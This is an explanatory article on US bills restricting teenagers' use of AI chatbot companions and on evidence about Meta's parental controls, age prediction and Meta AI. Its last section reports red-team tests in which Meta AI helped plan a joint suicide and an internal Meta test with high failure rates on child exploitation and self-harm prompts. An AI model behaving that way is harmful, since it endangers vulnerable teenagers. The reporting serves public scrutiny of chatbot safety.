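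Critics of the bill's breadth have had some success. The original version, which Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025) prints beside the new one, required accounts and age checks for AI chatbots in general, so adults would have had to prove their age to use an ordinary assistant. The amended bill requires them only for companions. EFF welcomed the change but still worries that a customer service chatbot could count as a companion if it sympathised with a frustrated customer. That seems unlikely for most such chatbots, because the bill exempts those that can only give limited replies on a narrow subject. It is less clear whether a general assistant like Meta AI would count. Because each mistake could cost $250,000, a cautious company might block all teenagers from it, even for homework help.

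### The CHATBOT Act

Another bill, the CHATBOT Act, would keep parental choice but require companies to build it into their products. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, two days before the committee vote on the GUARD Act. The CHATBOT Act's full name is the U.S. Senate's *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026).

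As introduced, the bill would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a "family account" controlled by a parent. Before opening an account for a teenager aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent and get verifiable consent. If the parent later withdrew consent, the company would have to disable the account. A family account would be optional for teenagers, but the company would fix the main settings at their most protective level for those without one.

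A parent with a family account could limit the teenager's time, turn off notifications, rewards and purchases, and stop the chatbot from sending messages unprompted. The parent could also decide how long the chatbot remembered what the teenager had told it. Most controversially, the parent could read a full record of the teenager's conversations and use tools to "monitor, analyze, and understand, at scale" what was in them. Meta's topic insights, by contrast, show only a word such as "Relationships."

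The sponsors of the CHATBOT Act want to put "parents, not Big Tech, in charge", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Their bill answers much of the complaint about relying on parents' vigilance, because a teenager whose parent did nothing would get no account, whereas Meta's plan would have left the characters on by default. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Counseling Association support the bill, as do several conservative groups.

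It might have done little about Meta's AI characters, however, because the version introduced in April covered only services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot. That presumably includes the separate Meta AI app but not Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, where teenagers chatted with the characters.

The Commerce Committee amended the bill and approved it by voice vote on 5 August 2026. According to Cruz's remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, where a family account existed, tell the parents. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that bereaved parents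 attended this session too, holding pictures of their children. They were pressing for stronger protection in general, so it would be wrong to assume that all of them supported only a ban.

### The civil-liberties objection

EFF opposes the CHATBOT Act as well as the GUARD Act. Shortly before the August amendments, Mullin (2026) argued in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that Congress would be choosing one intrusive style of parenting for everyone. Some parents watch closely, some set general rules, and many are still working out what they think. The bill would make every covered company build the same monitoring system and offer it to parents of 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds alike.

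EFF's privacy argument concerns the full record of a teenager's conversations with a chatbot, which may cover health, sex, religion and trouble at home. A complete archive would attract hackers, identity thieves and people looking for evidence in lawsuits. Someone could also get access to it by taking over an account or during a family dispute. The danger is probably worst for a teenager asking for help with an abusive parent, since the abuser might control the family account.

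Part of this argument is overstated. Many chatbot services already save conversations, so hackers would have a target even without the bill. The bill also restricts what companies may do with personal data they collect to comply with it. But a parent could still read the record, and a teenager who expects that may stop asking questions.

Another objection is that requiring parental consent restricts teenagers' access to information. Since 1998, Congress has required websites to get parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13, and the CHATBOT Act would extend the same kind of consent to older teenagers. EFF observes that a 17-year-old needs no such permission to borrow a library book, read Wikipedia or search Google, and sees no reason to require it for asking an AI assistant the same question. This argument is convincing for a question about history or contraception,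 but much less so for a character that tells a teenager it misses her, which has no equivalent in a library book. Unlike the CHATBOT Act, the GUARD Act tries to separate these two cases.

EFF also expects the bill to lead to age checks, although the text says it doesn't require them. A company would be liable if the circumstances implied that a user was a minor, even if it didn't actually know, so the safe response would be to check everybody. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* similarly argues that adults would lose their anonymity, and adds that the bill would fix today's design of parental controls in law.

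EFF would rather have regulators use existing law against deceptive or unsafe products, and let parents who want close monitoring choose a service that offers it. That protects privacy better than the CHATBOT Act, but it again relies on parents to make a choice, and some won't.

Some privacy advocates would regulate the chatbot itself rather than rely on parents or age checks. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a bill that would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can remember what they say. The digital rights group Public Knowledge supports it partly because it doesn't require age verification, according to Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*. Senators still disagreed about parental choice. Cruz wanted parents to be able to allow a longer memory, which could help a child learning a language, while Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat,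 thought unlimited memory was a risk to children.

### The facts in dispute

People who disagree about how much authority parents should have will not all be won over by data. But much of the argument about Meta's controls depends on four factual questions:

- **Do parents use the tools?** Optional controls can't protect a teenager whose parents never set them up. If few parents do, the case for a ban or for compulsory consent becomes much stronger.
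- **Do summaries show parents what matters?** If a list of topics is enough to reveal trouble, parents can help without reading private messages. If it isn't, they need alerts or transcripts, or someone else has to take responsibility.
- **Do companies correctly identify teenagers?** Meta's protections fail when it mistakes a teenager for an adult. A legal ban would fail in the same way, and stricter checks would cost adults more of their privacy.
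- **Is the assistant that stays on safe?** Meta's decision to deny parents an off switch for Meta AI is defensible only if its default protections work. A ban that covered the characters but left the assistant available would rely on those protections too.

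## What the evidence says on the disputed points

Most of the evidence comes from Meta's social media tools, which are older than its chatbots, and much of it became public only because states and families sued. The evidence is stronger on some disputed points than on others.

### How many parents use supervision

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified under oath in August 2026 in the states' case against Meta. He could not recall whether the company had ever disclosed what share of teen accounts had parental controls turned on, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

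The only public figure on use of supervision is from the end of 2022, when fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned it on, according to a Washington Post report that Social Media Today quoted. The Post's sources were anonymous. Use was probably low partly because Instagram had launched supervision only that year. But The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* reported that Meta's own child-safety experts had long warned against relying on such features because families rarely used them.

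In April 2026 Meta said the number of American teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled since the previous year. It gave no starting figure, so the claim doesn't show how common supervision is. A rise from 3% to 6% would be a doubling, and so would a rise from 30% to 60%. If the share was still just under 10% in 2025, doubling it would leave about four in five teenagers without supervision. The share may also have grown less than the number, because over roughly the same period Meta was moving accounts with adult birthdays into Teen Accounts, which increased the pool of teenagers who could enrol.

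Enrolment is also a poor measure of how closely parents watch. EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026) notes that users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen their settings. Under the August 2026 settlement, only a parent can lift the two-hour daily limit or the overnight block. Teenagers who want more Instagram therefore have a good reason to get a parent to sign up. This will probably raise enrolment, and some of the new supervisors will sign up to relax the rules. However, the settlement forbids Meta from recommending to these parents settings looser than the defaults.

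The states' case also produced figures for two other optional tools. According to internal documents, 1.8% used Take a Break, which reminds teenagers to stop scrolling, and 8.7% used Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. When Meta launched Take a Break in 2021, Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. He agreed in court that parents had no way of knowing how few teenagers had set them, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). He also said the low uptake became "entirely moot" in late 2024, when Meta turned the feature on by default for teenagers.

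Teenagers set these tools themselves, so the figures don't measure what parents do, but they do show how much use depends on the default setting. Francesco Fogu, a director of product design at Instagram, conceded that Meta knew fewer people would use the tools if it left them off by default. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on the tools, testified that leadership did not approve turning on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers. He said that turning on safety features by default would have noticeably reduced engagement.

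Parents may not be entirely to blame for low use, either. In May 2026, Bridgette Norring, whose son died after buying a counterfeit pill from a dealer he met on Snapchat, gave the Senate a packet of internal company documents. *Testimony* (Norring, 2026) quotes one in which Snap described the main purpose of its parental controls as having "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and the press to". In another, TikTok employees discussed a hidden option that let teenagers unlink themselves from a parent. Meta discussed making features "more challenging for parents" in a 2021 document. Norring campaigns for the GUARD Act and chose the excerpts, so they are the worst ones and come with little context. Still, if companies make controls hard to find, they are partly responsible for low use.

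All this counts against the off switch that Meta promised in October 2025, because it would have done nothing until a parent found it. It doesn't specifically support a ban, because neither the CHATBOT Act's compulsory consent nor the pause on AI characters relies on parents to act first. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who approved the settlement, had the same worry about its parental controls, and asked how the restrictions would work for teenagers whose parents were unwilling or unable to monitor their accounts, the Daily Journal reported.

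### Whether supervision changes what teenagers do

Parents who use the controls may not achieve much with them, according to Meta's own research. Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends) was a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents by Meta and the University of Chicago. It found that parental supervision, including time limits and restricted access, had no measurable effect on compulsive use of social media, according to ContentGrip's *Meta’s internal study suggests parental controls don’t curb teen social media overuse*. Other reports said it had "little effect". Teenagers who had been through stressful events were also worse at regulating their use, according to ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026). The study became public in February 2026 through testimony at a Los Angeles trial in which a young woman was suing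 Meta and other companies.

This is awkward for Meta, which was promising parents more controls at the time, but "no effect" is too strong a conclusion to draw from a survey. Parents often tighten the rules because a child is already in trouble, so strict households may include more teenagers with a problem, which would hide a real benefit of the rules.

A trial that the British government ran in May 2026 is better evidence on what happens when families actually impose limits. It assigned 309 households with teenagers aged 13 to 17 to one of three restrictions for a month:

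- 15 minutes a day on each social media app
- a curfew from 9 pm to 7 am
- no social media apps at all.

Teenagers in all three groups of a month-long trial of social media restrictions reported better sleep, mood and concentration, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. Many also felt cut off from their friends. Every household had some restriction, so the trial can't show how families who changed nothing would have fared. The results are also self-reported, and participants knew the trial was about restrictions.

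ICTbusiness' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reported that many teenagers got around the limits by using other devices, using virtual private networks (which hide a user's location) or giving a false age. Participants generally wanted some restrictions, but preferred rules that loosened with age and came with parental guidance. The think tank ITIF takes a similar position.

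The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Project MYST asked about whatever rules families already had, while the British households had agreed to apply a specific one. It seems likely that firm limits help somewhat and that ordinary supervision is often not very firm.

Neither study was about chatbots, which matters when judging a control that blocks AI characters. Blocking removes the character, so it doesn't depend on the teenager's self-control the way a time limit on a hard-to-put-down app does. Blocking is more likely to fail because the teenager finds another companion elsewhere, which no control on Instagram can prevent.

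### What parents learn from summaries and alerts

Meta's main evidence that supervision helps families is that enrolment has doubled. It cited the increase in the April announcement that introduced topic insights, and said it was encouraged that its tools were "proving helpful to families". The increase shows interest in supervision, but a parent can enrol, look at the list of topics every week and still miss a crisis.

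The announcement reports no test of whether topic insights help parents notice problems. Meta consulted its new AI Wellbeing Expert Council while developing them, but expert advice, though useful, doesn't show whether they work. A simple test would be to show parents the topic lists from several teenagers, some of whom had asked about self-harm or an eating disorder, and check whether the parents could identify those teenagers. Because the topics are so broad, the parents would probably do little better than chance.

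The alerts about suicide and self-harm should do better, since they respond to what a teenager wrote. How much better depends on how many dangerous chats the system misses and how many of its alerts are false. Without a figure for missed chats, a lack of alerts shouldn't reassure parents.

The alerts about chats also have weaker legal backing than Meta's search alerts. The settlement requires Instagram and Facebook to tell supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The supervision terms that EFF (2026) quotes do not mention chats with Meta AI, so Meta could apparently drop the chat alerts without breaching those terms.

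Under those terms, a supervising parent will see the username of everyone who messages the teenager, and will get a notice within a day when the teenager first communicates directly with any adult. Oddly, the parent sees only a broad topic if the teenager confides in Meta AI.

More detail might reduce teenagers' trust. Besides its earlier privacy objections, EFF says that Meta has no very good way to check that the supervising adult is a parent. These arguments are good reasons to worry about transcripts, but they don't measure how many teenagers would stop confiding in a chatbot, or move to another one, if a parent could read the chats. That question needs research, and the case for the CHATBOT Act's full record depends heavily on the answer.

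### How well Meta identifies teenagers

Meta's age prediction looks for clues that contradict the birthday on an account. Meta has given the most detail about how it finds children under 13. Its *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes AI that searches posts, comments, bios and captions for signs such as birthday celebrations and school grades. In some countries, the AI also scans photos and videos for visual signs of age. For older users, Meta says it estimates age from their activity and reviews reports from other users.

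By May 2026 the system had moved "millions of accounts" in the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom into teen protections on Instagram. Meta was extending it to Brazil and the European Union at that time, and on 9 November it announced a worldwide extension that it expected to reach millions more teenagers. Facebook and later Threads will follow, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Meta uses AI to place millions of teens in age-appropriate Instagram accounts* (2026). In Australia, Meta also uses a signal from Apple about the user's age range.

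Meta has moved millions of accounts that it identified as belonging to teenagers, but that count doesn't show how many teenagers it missed or how many of those accounts belonged to adults. Measuring this would require running the system on accounts whose owners' ages are known.

There is some reason to think that many teenagers are registered with adult birthdays. In chats from June 2023 that Norring gave the Senate, TikTok employees discussed a finding that 85% of the app's "teen" users were registered as 18 or older. The figure comes without an explanation of how it was calculated, and it may not hold for Instagram. Norring also gave the Senate a 2023 Meta document about a decision not to trigger age verification in certain cases because of "the potential revenue impact". PPC Land (2026) reported that the European Commission provisionally found in April 2026 that Instagram and Facebook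 were not doing enough to keep out children under 13.

The settlement sets the first numerical limits on Meta's errors. They apply to the share of actual 13- to 17-year-olds whom Meta wrongly takes for adults. The agreement calls this the false positive rate, which is confusing, since a "positive" here is a teenager who passes as an adult. According to ComplexDiscovery, the limits depend on whether Meta uses a commercially available method or its own:

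| Method and deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial method, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own method, within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own method, within two years | 5% | 10% |

In the first year, Meta's own method could misclassify 140 of every 1,000 users aged 16 and 17 as adults and still comply. A 16-year-old who passes as an adult can chat with AI characters despite the January pause.

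The real number could be higher, because the limits exclude teenagers who cheat the check. Meta must watch for users who seem to have cheated and test them again, but nobody has set a maximum for how many may get through. New York's rule for social media, which takes effect in January 2027, is stricter on this point and requires companies to detect 98% of attempts at circumvention. But it still allows an error rate of 15% for 17-year-olds. Telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old is hard, and any system that relies on estimates will get many of them wrong.

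Meta could identify more teenagers by treating every user whose age is in doubt as a teenager. The settlement allows this because it sets no limit on how many adults Meta may mistake for teenagers and requires only a way to appeal. The settlement also requires Meta to apply teen protections to any new user who has not had an age check within 14 days, whatever age they gave. This helps teenagers but inconveniences adults, some of whom will have to prove their age.

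Proving age with identity documents creates a risk that they will be stolen. Discord, a chat service, said in October 2025 that a breach at an outside vendor may have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, which the vendor had been using to review appeals about age. The GUARD Act would probably let fewer teenagers pass as adults than Meta's age estimates do, because it requires stronger proof, but it would also create many more photos of identity documents that could be stolen.

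Outside checks should eventually provide better figures. An accredited outside tester must check each of Meta's methods every year, and an independent auditor will report to the attorneys general, with public summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The first deadline for the error rates is a year after the settlement takes effect. Until then, no one outside Meta can say with much confidence how many teenagers its protections miss.

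### Whether Meta AI is safe for teenagers

In August 2025 Common Sense Media, the children's media group, published the best-known outside test of the Meta AI assistant, though the test is now mostly out of date. Adult testers used the assistant through accounts registered to teenagers. In one conversation it helped plan a joint suicide, and it brought the subject up again in later chats. The group rated Meta AI an unacceptable risk and said nobody under 18 should use it. Meta replied that it did not permit content encouraging suicide or eating disorders, and that it was working on the problems.

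Testers who look for failures can show that they happen, but not how often an ordinary teenager would encounter one. Even a low rate of conversations like that would be alarming. At the time, the result strongly supported Common Sense Media's view and made Meta's refusal to let parents turn the assistant off hard to defend. Meta announced its retraining at the end of the same month, so the test isn't evidence of how the assistant behaves now.

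In November 2025 Common Sense Media and Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford, published a second, more recent report, which tested Meta AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as sources of emotional support for teenagers. The assistants had become better at responding to explicit mentions of suicide in short exchanges, but they did worse in longer, more realistic conversations where the warning signs came gradually. Some of the testing presumably took place before Meta's autumn changes, and all of it came before the clinicians' review and the alerts of July 2026. The weakness may plausibly have persisted, though, because teenagers in trouble often don't say so.

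At the New Mexico trial, Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified for the state, presented an internal Meta report from June 2025 on red-teaming, in which testers try to get unsafe responses from a chatbot. The chatbot failed in 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those on sexual crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm.

Meta replied that it never released the product because of these results. This is a good but partial answer. A company that finds such failures and cancels the launch is using its tests properly. The percentages don't describe Meta AI as teenagers use it today or the chats of ordinary users, so they shouldn't count as a failure rate for the assistant.

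Meta can measure how often its chatbots fail on each subject, to a tenth of a percentage point. Its April 2026 announcement only restated the film-rating goal for Meta AI, the assistant that teenagers still have. Parents would learn far more from Meta AI's failure rates on teen accounts before and after the changes. If those rates are low, publishing them would be the easiest way for Meta to justify not letting parents turn the assistant off.
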